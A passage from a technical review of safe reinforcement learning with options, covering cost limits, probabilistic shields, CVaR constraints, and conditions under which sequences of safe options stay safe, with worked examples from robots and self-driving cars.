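Worst-case training needs a list of possible models but no probabilities. OC3 needs a probability distribution over models, a tail fraction and a loss limit. SARiCoS needs only a reward threshold, because it does not represent uncertainty about the model. OC3 depends on the probabilities being roughly right. If the designer put the probability of a slippery floor at 1 per cent when it was really 10, OC3 would allow the robot to leap, because by that estimate the worst tenth of episodes would have an average return of 80.

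Designers do not always have to draw up the set by hand. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026), which presents a method for agents without options, mentions that researchers often build the set from an ensemble, a group of models trained to predict what the environment does next. The models' predictions tend to differ where data are scarce, so the agent becomes cautious there. But the models can also share an error. If all the data come from dry floors, every model may underestimate the danger of a wet one.

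How much performance a method loses depends on the options available. On a normal floor, the hopping robot loses 70 points by stopping and 30 by sliding. The typical loss is unclear from the published experiments, because neither *Learning Robust Options* nor the OC3 paper reports the average return lost in exchange for protection against a wrong model.

If a spilled liquid makes the floor more slippery than in any model used for training, so that sliding returns −80, neither worst-case training nor OC3 offers a guarantee. The robot that stops may still be safe, but only because stopping also happens to work on that floor.

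Hiraoka and colleagues tested OC3 outside its training range. They replaced the training distribution with a uniform one and widened it step by step. At twice the original width, for example, the half-cheetah's torso mass could be as high as 19 instead of 13. When the range was wide, OC3 had a higher average return than the average-case method. This supports the idea that training for bad cases helps somewhat with worse ones, but it does not show that OC3 still met its loss limit.

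OC3 also keeps the same distribution over models however often the real robot slips. Hiraoka and colleagues propose letting the agent update that distribution from experience. A hopper that kept slipping could then learn to expect slippery floors and leap less often, as long as the first few falls did not disable it.

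## Can explicit rules keep options within safe limits?

The methods so far all measure safety by the agent's reward. A designer can instead state what must not happen and record violations in a separate cost signal. The agent can then learn to keep its total cost under a limit. Alternatively, a shield can block unsafe choices, or make them less likely, before the agent acts on them.

### Enforcing a cost limit

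Let J be the expected return of a policy, J_c its expected total cost per episode and d the limit. The usual method subtracts a penalty for exceeding the limit. The weight of the penalty, λ, is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it changes during training:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Here η is the step size. As in OC3, λ rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

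Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route with a return of 10, on which it enters a forbidden area in 30 per cent of episodes, or a long route with a return of 7 and no violations. The limit is 0.1 violations per episode. The short route becomes the worse choice once the expected penalty, 0.3λ, exceeds the 3-point difference in return, so λ has to reach 10. With a step size of η = 0.1, λ grows by 0.02 per update, so if it starts at zero the robot keeps using the short route for 500 updates. On the long route the robot is under the limit, so λ falls by 0.01 per update and the robot soon switches back. In the long run it takes the short route a third of the time, which averages 0.1 violations per episode.

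Most agents change their behaviour more gradually than this robot, but Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the same oscillation and overshoot, which lead agents to break constraints during training. The ordinary update to λ responds only to the accumulated error, so they added terms for the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the agent may also break the rule while learning if λ starts too small, or learn too slowly if it starts too large.

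A limit on an average still allows isolated unsafe actions. To prevent them, the method in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the budget left in an episode into a limit for the next step and changes any action that would exceed that limit.

### Agents that are safe because they stand still

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) combines a Lagrange multiplier with a two-level agent called ITES. The high-level policy sets a nearby subgoal every few steps, and the low-level policy moves towards it, much like an option with a fixed duration. One network learns to recognise unsafe states and steers the high-level policy towards safe subgoals, while the multiplier limits the expected cost of the rest of the episode. The low-level policy also trains on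 movements predicted by a learned model of the environment, and is penalised if those movements lead to unsafe states.

A violation count means little without a success rate, as a test of a simulated four-legged robot in a C-shaped maze shows. Each step too close to a wall counted as one violation, and the limit was 25 per episode of up to 500 steps. ITES reached the goal in 88 per cent of episodes and averaged 15.2 violations. Three methods without a hierarchy also stayed under the limit, averaging 6.8, 13 and 19.4 violations, but they never reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues explain that these agents had few violations mainly because they did not move.

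Gorbov and colleagues also write that ITES met its limits consistently across seeds. Their figures for this maze make that doubtful, because they report a spread of 17.3 around the average cost of 15.2. If the spread is a standard deviation, some costs must have been above 25, since costs between 0 and 25 with that average cannot vary so much. In a harder, W-shaped maze, the limit allowed 200 unsafe steps out of 500. ITES took 183 and reached the goal in 35 per cent of episodes.

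Removing the safety training from the low-level policy made costs in the C-shaped maze vary more, because the robot could break the rule while following an option that ended at a safe subgoal.

### Limits on the worst fraction of journeys

Like McCarthy and colleagues, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023), in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, limit the CVaR of the total cost instead of its average, for example to make it unlikely that an electric car runs out of charge on a motorway. Their method, CoSHRL, first trains a low-level agent to travel between nearby points and to estimate the whole distribution of costs for each such trip. A search algorithm then connects waypoints into a route from start to goal. It adds a new leg only if the average cost in the worst fraction α of journeys stays within a limit K:

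$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big(\sum_i C(x_i, x_{i+1})\Big) \le K$$

Here C(x_i, x_{i+1}) is the random cost of the leg between two neighbouring waypoints. Suppose a route has two legs, each of which independently costs nothing 90 per cent of the time and 10 otherwise. The total cost is 0 in 81 per cent of cases, 10 in 18 per cent and 20 in 1 per cent. The average cost is 2, but the worst tenth of journeys cost 11 on average. A limit of 10 on the average cost of all journeys allows this route, while the same limit on the average cost of the worst tenth rules it out.

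This calculation treats the legs as independent. If a wet floor raises the cost of both legs on the same days, the worst tenth of journeys have an average cost of 20, and the search underestimates the risk.

The low-level agent ignores the limit K and learns the shortest way to each waypoint, so the designer can change K and rerun the search without retraining. But only the choice of waypoints keeps the agent out of danger, because between waypoints it takes the shortest way even if a slightly longer one would be safer.

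Lu and colleagues tested CoSHRL in a maze with two hazardous areas, where each step inside them added a cost of 1. CoSHRL reached the goal almost every time. With a cost limit of 4, 4 per cent of its paths exceeded the limit, and with limits of 7 and 10, 6 per cent did. Two constrained methods without a hierarchy almost never reached the goal. In a second test, each hazardous step added a random cost of 0, 1 or 2, and the limit was 10. SORB, in the last row below, also plans with waypoints but has no cost limit.

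| Method | Average cost in the worst fraction α | Average cost in the worst tenth | Paths costing more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, α = 0.9 | 8.47 | 14.67 | 16% |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.5 | 9.20 | 13.22 | 11% |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.1 | 12.11 | 12.11 | 7% |
| SORB | – | 15.14 | 30.5% |

CoSHRL met the two looser limits but exceeded the strictest one, averaging 12.11 against a limit of 10. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the learned cost distributions, which use a fixed set of values and cut off the long tail. This error matters because a limit on the worst tenth depends on the tail. They prove that the search returns only paths within the limit, but they assume the learned costs are correct.

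In this maze, the agent could avoid most of the risk without taking a much longer path. Its average path was 47.8 steps at α = 0.9 and 48.6 at the stricter setting of α = 0.1, compared with 53 for SORB.

### Shields that act before the agent does

Unlike a cost limit, which influences what an agent learns, a shield intervenes when the agent chooses an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a way to generate shields automatically from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. The shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations, but no information about how the agent learns.

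Such a shield treats every action as either safe or unsafe, which is a problem when sensor readings are uncertain. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) use probabilities instead. In their example, a car's sensors indicate an obstacle ahead with 80 per cent probability, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with 90 per cent probability. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the car would otherwise accelerate or brake with equal probability, and braking is completely safe, the chance that it accelerates drops from 50 to 22 per cent. Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one in every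 state, according to the shield's model.

That model normally covers one step. In a game like Pac-Man, extending it to three steps reduced violations by about 30 per cent. But the shield needed 24 sensors instead of 4, and with a fourth step each evaluation took 27 seconds instead of a hundredth of a second. This approach is impractical for an option that runs for 20 steps.

### How safe is a whole option?

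Probabilistic Option Shielding (POS), the method of Ascari and colleagues, keeps the one-step model and learns from experience how the risks add up. It defines the safety of an option as the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps:

$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Suppose option o starts in state s and runs for T = 20 steps, each safe with probability 0.99. The probability that the whole option is safe is then 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. An 18 per cent chance of breaking the rule is a good reason to avoid the option, but a shield that checks one step at a time would block few, if any, of its actions. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the risks at different steps are independent given the states and actions.

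To calculate the expectation directly, the agent would need to know how the environment responds to every action. Ascari and colleagues avoid this with a recursive equation:

$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}_{a,s'}\Big[P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big)\Big]$$

If the option ends in the next state s′, it carries no further risk, so the current step's safety is multiplied by 1. If the option continues, the multiplier is the safety of the remaining steps. For example, if the current step has a safety of 0.99, the option ends with probability 0.25, and the remaining steps have a safety of 0.80, the result is 0.99 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80), or about 0.84.

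The equation is useful only if it has a single solution. If an option circles forever in a perfectly safe area, each step has a safety of 1, so the equation reduces to the option's safety being equal to itself, and every number satisfies it. Ascari and colleagues therefore assume that every option ends within some fixed number of steps, N. They prove that the equation then has exactly one solution, which the agent can reach from any initial guess by applying the equation at most N times.

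The proof compares two different initial guesses. After k applications, the results can differ by at most the probability that the option is still running after k steps. This probability is zero after N steps, so the initial guess no longer affects the result. A designer can meet the assumption by giving each option a maximum duration.

### Learning the critic and choosing an option

The agent doesn't know the expectation in the recursive equation, so it learns a safety critic, P̂, in the same way as it learns values. After each step of an option, it calculates a target y and moves its estimate towards it:

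$$y = P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big[\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,\hat P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big]$$

$$\hat P(\text{safe}\mid s,o) \leftarrow \hat P(\text{safe}\mid s,o) + \alpha\,\big[y - \hat P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)\big]$$

Suppose the estimate for the current state is 0.95, the step has a safety of 0.99, the option is certain to continue, and the estimate for the next state is 0.90. The target is 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for the current state drops to about 0.944. Over many runs, low estimates near a hazard spread back to the states where the option starts.

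An option's safety does not depend on how often the agent chooses it, so the critic can learn from data collected under any policy over options, before or during the main training.

At each choice, POS reweights the policy over options, Π, by the estimated safety:

$$\Pi^{+}(o\mid s) = \frac{\hat P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)\;\Pi(o\mid s)}{\sum_{o'}\hat P(\text{safe}\mid s,o')\;\Pi(o'\mid s)}$$

A car might have to choose between a crowded street, with a safety of 0.1, and a detour, with a safety of 0.95. If the unshielded policy would choose the street 60 per cent of the time, the shield reduces this to about 14 per cent. But if the reward favours the street and training raises the unshielded preference to 99 per cent, the shielded car still chooses it 91 per cent of the time. The shield blocks an option completely only if its estimated safety is zero. Yang and colleagues anticipated this problem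 in their one-step method and added a separate penalty for unsafe policies, which the POS formula lacks.

The rule also favours short options. If each step has a safety of 0.99, a five-step option has a safety of 0.95 and a 20-step option has a safety of 0.82. Four five-step options in a row carry the same total risk as one 20-step option, but the shield compares only the next option with its alternatives.

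### Tests in a simulated city

Ascari and colleagues tested POS in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal. An episode ended early if the agent broke a rule or ran out of time. Half of the episodes took place during school time, when pedestrians stood on the shortest route. The agent had four options, one for each direction, and each option took it to the next intersection.

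The large map had 43 by 43 cells and a military zone that the agent was never allowed to enter, so the safe route required a long detour. The other map had 23 by 23 cells and simulated inertia by making the agent repeat its previous move, instead of the one it had chosen, with probability 0.3. Each method trained for 500,000 steps with ten seeds. The table shows how much POS reduced violations during training.

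| Map | Compared with | Critic trained beforehand | Critic learned during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options without a shield | almost no violations | 87% fewer |
| Large | Options with a Lagrange multiplier | almost no violations | 83% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options with a Lagrange multiplier | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options with a penalty in the reward | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
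| Stochastic | One-step shield without options | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

POS also learned to reach the goal by a near-optimal route on both maps. On the large map, the one-step shield had few violations, but its agent never learned to reach the goal, so comparing its violations with those of POS would be misleading.

The percentages don't show how many violations remained. In preliminary runs with three seeds, the chosen Lagrangian setting had about 770 violations on the large map and 77 on the smaller one. If the main runs were similar, an agent that learned its critic during training still had about 130 violations on the large map and 15 on the smaller one. The preliminary runs also show that a multiplier is hard to tune. With a cost limit of zero on the large map, the smallest step size for λ led to a good route but 817 violations. The largest step size cut violations to 206, but the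 agent never reached the goal.

The near-zero violation count with a pretrained critic calls for similar caution, because it appears to cover only the later training of the policy and not the earlier option runs that the critic learned from. An engineer could collect those runs in a simulator, but if a real car had to collect them, some of the violations would happen during that collection instead.

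In these tests, Ascari and colleagues wrote the options by hand, assumed the safety rules were correct and gave the agent noise-free sensors. These conditions favoured the shield, which is strongest when an action has a safety of exactly zero, as a move into a pedestrian did here. With uncertain sensors, the safety estimates would be less extreme, and a strong preference for reward could outweigh them. Because the options were fixed, the experiments also didn't test whether the method works while an agent is still learning its options, as agents do in option-critic.

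### Building the rules into driving manoeuvres

In POS, an option can start anywhere, and the shield changes how likely the agent is to choose it. In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) instead used the options' starting and stopping conditions. Option-critic lets options start anywhere and has the agent learn when to stop them. De Cooman and Suykens defined options for motorway driving, such as changing speed by about 2 metres per second or moving one lane to the left. An option can start only if a check predicts that the manoeuvre is safe. The car repeats the check at every step, and the option stops as soon as the check fails.

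The check uses the distance that two cars need to brake. Let Δx be the gap between them, v_L and v_F the speeds of the leading and following cars, and b the maximum braking rate of both. The gap must satisfy

$$\min\left(\Delta x,\;\; \Delta x + \frac{v_L^2}{2b} - \frac{v_F^2}{2b}\right) > \Delta x_{\text{safe}}$$

where Δx_safe is the smallest acceptable gap. Suppose the leading car drives at 20 metres per second and the following car at 30, and both can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. They need 40 and 90 metres to stop. If they start 60 metres apart, 10 metres remain when both have stopped, which is enough if the smallest acceptable gap is 5 metres. If they start 50 metres apart, nothing remains and the manoeuvre is not allowed.

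The program checks a lane change by testing the criterion with the car already in the new lane and at positions in between, keeping all other traffic where it is now. This is a rough prediction for a manoeuvre that takes about five seconds, so the repeated checks are important. An emergency option is always available in case no other option passes. It slows the car as fast as the safety limits allow and keeps it in its current lateral position, unless that position is unsafe.

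De Cooman and Suykens compared an ordinary policy, which chose speed and position directly, with three ways of using the options. The agent could run one option at a time, combine an option for speed with one for steering, or use options for steering while choosing its speed freely. The last arrangement, which they called hybrid options, earned the highest average reward and varied least between ten random seeds. Lane changes took close to five seconds with all three arrangements, while the ordinary policy's lane changes varied widely in duration and were often abrupt.

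No agent crashed in training or evaluation, including the ordinary policy without options, whose actions De Cooman and Suykens restricted with the same braking criterion. The absence of crashes is therefore evidence for the criterion. The options made driving smoother and more predictable, and they let a reviewer see at any moment which manoeuvre the car is carrying out.

All the tests ran in a proprietary simulator where the other drivers followed fixed, deterministic rules. Ten training runs per method could also easily miss a rare kind of crash. The criterion assumes that both cars brake equally well. In the example with a 60-metre gap, suppose worn tyres reduce the following car's braking rate from 5 to 4 m/s². It now needs 112.5 metres to stop instead of 90, and hits the leading car even though the check allowed the manoeuvre.

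### Hazards that the rules leave out

A rule can cover a hazard that the reward does not reflect, but only if someone has specified the hazard and the sensors detect it. The safety critic in POS learns only from the one-step model, not from actual damage. Suppose one street in LogiCity had an open manhole that the rules did not cover. The model would give every step towards it a safety of 1, and the critic would keep rating the option as safe however often the car fell in. The same would happen with a pedestrian whom the sensors always missed.

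Yang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a car-racing game where driving onto the grass broke the rule. The sensors detected grass near the car but did not capture the car's inertia. Even with perfect sensor readings, a shield that rejected every action it classed as unsafe led to 18 per cent more violations than no shield. Their probabilistic shield, together with the penalty for unsafe policies, halved the violations. They suggest that an agent with insufficient sensors has to act a little unsafely to learn what the sensors miss.

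Even correct rules and perfect sensors would not limit the risk of a whole episode. POS checks one option at a time without accounting for where it leaves the agent, and proving that safe parts combine into a safe whole requires further assumptions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limitation. Suppose an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each room has a safe door and a fatal one, and the acceptable risk of death is 50 per cent. An agent that would choose the fatal door in only one room meets this limit, but an agent that would choose it in both always dies. A shield's decision depends only on the room the agent has entered. If it allows the fatal door in both rooms, it lets the second agent through, and if it blocks the fatal door in either room, it interferes with an agent that met the limit.

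No shield can therefore guarantee a limit on overall risk without interfering with some acceptable policies. Heck and colleagues propose shields that record the agent's earlier choices and become more permissive as they process more examples, while always staying within the limit. However, the designer needs a probabilistic model of the environment to build them, a requirement that POS was designed to avoid.

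## Does a set of safe options make a safe agent?

Checking one option at a time is enough only if safe options make a safe agent. The 2021 version of *Safe Option-Critic* assumes that if every part of a hierarchy respects the safety conditions, the whole hierarchy is automatically safe. Jain and colleagues present their method as a first step towards building such parts.

The argument is sound if "respects" means that an option is safe from every state in which the agent could start it. Every accident happens while some option is running, so if no option causes one, neither does the agent. But few options can meet that standard. A car already moving too fast and too close to a wall will hit it whichever option takes over. In practice, engineers test an option from the states where they expect it to start, and this weaker kind of safety does not guarantee that a sequence of options is safe.

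### Two safe options that crash

Suppose a self-driving car has a cruise option and a turn option. The cruise option drives along a straight road at the speed limit of 20 metres per second and ends 20 metres before a corner. The turn option brakes by up to 5 metres per second every second, then takes the corner, which is safe at 5 metres per second or less. If the car starts braking at speed v, its speed at the corner is

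$$v_{\text{corner}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 20} = \sqrt{v^2 - 200}$$

The turn option is therefore safe from any starting speed up to 15 metres per second. Its designer expects cars to arrive at 10 to 15 metres per second, tests it in that range and finds no accidents. The cruise option passes its own tests because nothing dangerous happens on the straight road. When the car runs the cruise option and then the turn option, it enters the corner at about 14 metres per second, nearly three times the safe speed for the corner.

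Training the turn option further would not help, because the car is already braking as hard as it can, so the cruise option has to end differently. Option-critic could learn this if it trained both options together on this road and a crash lowered the reward, because an option's value includes rewards received after it ends. The problem returns when engineers train the options separately or reuse the cruise option on a road with a sharper corner.

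### The missing condition

Let S_o be the set of states from which option o runs without breaking a safety rule, and E_o the set of states where it can end if it starts in S_o. The argument needs one more condition, which applies to every option o′ that the agent might choose next:

$$s \in E_o \;\text{ and }\; \pi_\Omega(o' \mid s) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \in S_{o'}$$

A sequence of options is safe if the first starts in a state from which it is safe and each option ends only in states from which the next is safe. The cruise option breaks this condition because it ends at 20 metres per second, but the turn option is safe only up to 15. If each option has at most a 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule or ending in a state from which the next is unsafe, ten in a row are safe with a probability of at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

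*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) traces this requirement to 1999 work by Burridge and colleagues. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) proposes a weaker one, that an option's starting set should overlap the previous option's ending set. Overlap makes a handover possible but not necessarily safe. If the cruise option ended at any speed between 10 and 20 metres per second, the two sets would overlap, but the car would still take the corner too fast whenever it arrived above 15.

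The same paper gives a good reason to compare actual states instead of written descriptions of them. Two sets of rules describing policies shared 77 conditions and had no conflicting ones, yet disagreed in 48.6 per cent of new states.

A designer can also meet the condition for all pairs of options at once by choosing one set of states that no option leaves and from which every option is safe. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly constrains each low-level skill with a control barrier function, which keeps the system inside a safe set, so the high-level policy only has to improve performance. This division is sound if all the skills share the same safe set. For the car, that set would exclude any speed at which it could not slow down in time for the next corner.

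### Racing cars that end a segment facing the wall

The junction problem also occurs in experiments. In *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated racing car with one option for each of five kinds of track segment, such as a straight or a sharp right turn. When they trained each option only to reach the end of its segment, the car sometimes finished a segment close to a wall and facing it, which made the next segment hard to complete.

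Their solution treats the choice of track as a game against an opponent. When an option ends in state s, it receives credit for the value of the worst segment that could follow:

$$V_{\text{end}}(s) = \min_{\sigma'} V(s,\sigma')$$

Suppose that finishing on the left side of the track is worth 10 if a left turn follows and 2 if a right turn follows, while finishing in the middle is worth 5 either way. The left side has the higher average value (6 against 5), but the option learns to finish in the middle because the worst case there is better (5 against 2).

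Jothimurugan and colleagues tested the options on sequences of up to 25 segments, some chosen at random and others by a search for the hardest track. Options trained against the worst case did better than those from all four rival methods. One rival also trained options from the states where earlier options had ended, but it still could not learn to complete long sequences. Training an option on difficult starting states doesn't help enough if the previous option isn't trained to avoid ending in them.

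*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that trains a robot's skills in the order the robot will use them. After training one skill, the method runs it many times, saves the simulator's state at each successful ending, and starts the next skill's training from those states. The later skill is therefore trained from realistic starting points, but the earlier skill isn't rewarded for leaving the robot in a better position. Changing the order of the skills would also require new training.

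### Three places to add safety

A designer can control an option's actions, where it may start, when it stops and which option follows it. *Safe Option-Critic* directly changes only the actions, to try to make each option safe on its own. The method does not check whether one option ends in a state that the next can handle.

**Starting states.** Option-critic left out starting sets because a state is either in a set or outside it, and gradient methods need quantities that change smoothly. *Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020), which shares two of Safe Option-Critic's three authors, replaces the set with a smooth "interest function" that gives each option a learned number for each state. This number reweights the policy over options, as the estimated safety does in the shield of Ascari and colleagues. The learning rule raises the interest of valuable options in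 states where the previous option tends to stop, which connects the end of one option to the start of the next.

When a fixed policy chose options at random in the four rooms, agents with interest functions reached the goal in roughly 100 fewer steps than ordinary option-critic, averaged over 70 runs. The options also specialised in different rooms. These experiments measured performance, and the learned functions would be a weak safeguard as they stand, because they are trained on return instead of recorded violations and only their relative size matters. If turning and emergency braking were the only options and both had an interest of 0.01 because neither was safe, the agent would choose between them as if it had no interest functions. The shield has this weakness too.

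A fixed threshold would be stricter. In a small demonstration with 16 options in a maze, Khetarpal and colleagues let the agent start only options whose interest exceeded a chosen level. Agents with fewer choices learned faster but ended up with worse policies. A designer using such a threshold for safety would need a fallback for states where no option exceeded it.

An agent can avoid some bad handovers by interrupting an option before its usual end. At 20 metres per second, the car must begin braking at least 37.5 metres before the corner, so it must leave the cruise option 17.5 metres early. The interruption rule of Sutton and colleagues would do this if, at that distance, the estimated value of continuing were already lower than that of choosing again. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) proves a similar result for agents that maximise average reward per step.

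Neither proof covers an agent that is still learning the values of its options, and *When Do Options Help?* (2026) gives a counterexample for that case. One option has a true value of 0.75, but an unlucky initial estimate puts it at 0. The agent therefore keeps running a different option, so it never tries the better one or corrects the estimate. If the neglected option were emergency braking, the agent might not discover its value until after an accident, if at all.

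An interruption can instead depend on a safety check. For example, De Cooman and Suykens's motorway options stop as soon as a braking test fails. Ascari and colleagues mention a related method, model-predictive shielding, which looks ahead and switches to a safe backup when it cannot certify the next action. Both methods can work before value estimates are accurate, but they need a good enough prediction and a backup that still works from the current state.

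The policy over options can refuse to start the turn option at 20 metres per second, but by then the car has no safe option left. The policy would have had to reject the cruise option earlier, which requires knowing what state that option will end in. A robot needs similar knowledge each time it switches skills. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) examines robots whose skills follow written instructions and camera images. In tests, a movement skill starts from a saved demonstration, but in a full task it may start after the robot has opened doors and changed its viewpoint. The paper proposes checking whether the next skill is ready to begin as well as whether the last one has finished.

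### Proving a bound for the whole sequence

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) makes the missing condition part of the design. Each option c has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. From every entry state, it must reach an exit state within that limit with a probability of at least p_c. For any two options, either all or none of the first's exit states must be entry states of the second. The same options are therefore available whichever exit state the agent reaches.

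The higher-level planner uses a simple model in which option c succeeds with probability p_c and otherwise the whole task fails. Neary and colleagues prove that the real agent's chance of completing the task is at least as high as the model predicts. For a fixed sequence of n options, this gives

$$P(\text{task succeeds}) \;\ge\; p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

One test of the method used a labyrinth of rooms, some of which contained lava. Touching lava meant failure, and the agent had to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95. Each action had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. The planner first chose the shortest route, through the lava rooms, and set a success target of 0.97 for the option that crossed the first of them. After 500,000 training steps, that option succeeded only 88 per cent of the time, so no route that included it could reach 0.95. The planner switched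 to a longer route with five options and a success target of 0.99 for each, which was just enough because 0.99⁵ is about 0.951. Measured success rates closely followed the predictions throughout training.

In another version, the agent rolled a ball through the labyrinth. The entry and exit conditions restricted the ball's position and limited its speed to 0.5 metres per second, so an option was not complete if the ball arrived too fast. The same kind of condition would have prevented the crash at the junction.

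In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) extended the method to agents that see only images of their surroundings. In that test the lava option's success rate improved to 94 per cent, but the predicted success of the whole route was only 91 per cent, and the planner again chose the longer way. They also reused trained options in new labyrinths. In one case, before the agent had taken a step in the new labyrinth, the method correctly predicted that it would meet its target.

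The theorem requires each p_c to hold from every entry state, but the experiments estimated it from 300 trial runs with randomly chosen entry states, which gives only an average success rate. Suppose an option has 100 entry states, always succeeds from 99 of them and always fails from the last. Its average success rate is 99 per cent, but if the previous option always ends in the bad state, the sequence fails every time, much as in the example of the car at the corner.

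Estimating success rates from a limited number of runs adds further uncertainty. The 2021 paper suggests Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for the margin of error. If an option succeeds in 297 of 300 runs, the formula gives a lower limit of about 92 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The combined lower limit for five such options is only about 66 per cent. A tighter calculation for success-or-failure data raises it to about 88 per cent, which is still below the target. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, though good enough for planning in these tests.

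Later researchers have tried to replace sampling with stronger guarantees. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić (2023) trains each policy together with a mathematical certificate that it will reach its target and avoid unsafe states with a given probability, then combines the certificates. The test environment had nine rooms and random movement. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) also builds a planner on top of policies for single rooms, and estimates how likely the agent is to enter each room at different places. This addresses the problem of the single bad entry state. However, the estimates come from a planner that chooses at random, and the final planner may use the entrances differently.

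*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to several agents acting at once. Each agent guarantees that it will keep its own rule if the others keep theirs. A contract for the turn option could likewise guarantee a safe corner if the car arrives at 15 metres per second or less. Such guarantees are still hard to prove for large neural networks. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) describe the lack of rigorous guarantees for these networks as a major barrier to deployment.

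### What single options did in the four rooms

The options in *Safe Option-Critic* would not pass a test like Neary's. In the 2021 version, Jain and colleagues plotted the action that each of four trained options preferred in every cell of the four rooms, next to a map of which option the agent would choose in each cell. Each option behaved safely in only part of the grid. The agent as a whole acted more sensibly than its individual options, with or without the penalty.

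Options trained with the penalty generally avoided the frozen hallway, while ordinary options treated the two hallways alike. But the options were not safe everywhere, so their safety alone cannot explain the agent's sensible behaviour. That behaviour also depended on the policy over options, which learned from return alone to pick each option mainly where it worked well. The pattern of switching between options was similar with and without the penalty.

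That policy had learned to reach one fixed goal. If the goal moved, the policy might run an option in a part of the grid where the option behaves badly, because every option can start anywhere. The plots show only one set of four options for each method. Running each option alone from every cell, and counting how often it entered the ice, would show how much of the agent's safety came from the options.

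## What do the gridworld and CartPole tests show?

Jain, Khetarpal and Precup tested Safe Option-Critic on three small problems as well as on Atari games. Both versions of the paper use a four-room gridworld with a patch of ice in one hallway. The 2018 version also uses CartPole, which the 2021 version replaces with a puddle in the middle of an open square. The tests give fair evidence that the penalty changes where an agent goes, but much weaker evidence that it helps the agent avoid danger, because the ice and the puddle do no harm on average.

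### Four rooms with ice

In both versions, an episode starts in a random cell and ends when the agent reaches a fixed goal worth 50 or has taken 500 steps. The agent has four options. One move in five goes in a random direction, and ordinary cells pay nothing. Frozen cells pay a random reward that averages 0. The versions differ in how random that reward is and how heavily the agent weighs it:

| | 2018 version | 2021 version |
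|---|---|---|
| Reward on the ice | uniform between −15 and 15 | normal, standard deviation 15 |
| Variance of that reward | 75 | 225 |
| Penalty weight ψ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| ψ × variance | 3.75 | 22.5 |
| Episodes per trial | 600 | 500 |
| Trials, each with a newly trained agent | 200 | 50 |

Once the value estimates have settled, the penalty for a first step on the ice is ψ times the variance. This penalty is six times as large in 2021, which gave the later agents a much stronger incentive to avoid the ice.

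The 2018 and 2021 versions of *Safe Option-Critic* both report that returns varied less between trials with the penalty than with ordinary option-critic. Jain and colleagues also mapped where trained agents went over 80 test trials. Ordinary agents used both hallways about equally, while agents with the penalty mostly used the one without ice, and sample routes fit this pattern. Both versions present the results as graphs and don't state how much the spread or the number of visits fell. The 2021 map also covers 80 trials, but the learning curves in that version come from 50, so it is unclear which agents the map describes.

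The maps also leave out the training period, although the method is meant to reduce visits to undesirable states then too. An agent could cross the ice hundreds of times in training and still produce a map that shows no crossings.

### What the ice can and cannot test

Giving the ice the same average reward as the floor is sensible, because if the ice had a lower average reward, ordinary option-critic would also learn to avoid it and the penalty's effect would be hard to isolate. But frozen and ordinary cells then differ only in variance, which is what the method penalises. The test therefore checks that the optimiser works, but not that variance is a good measure of danger.

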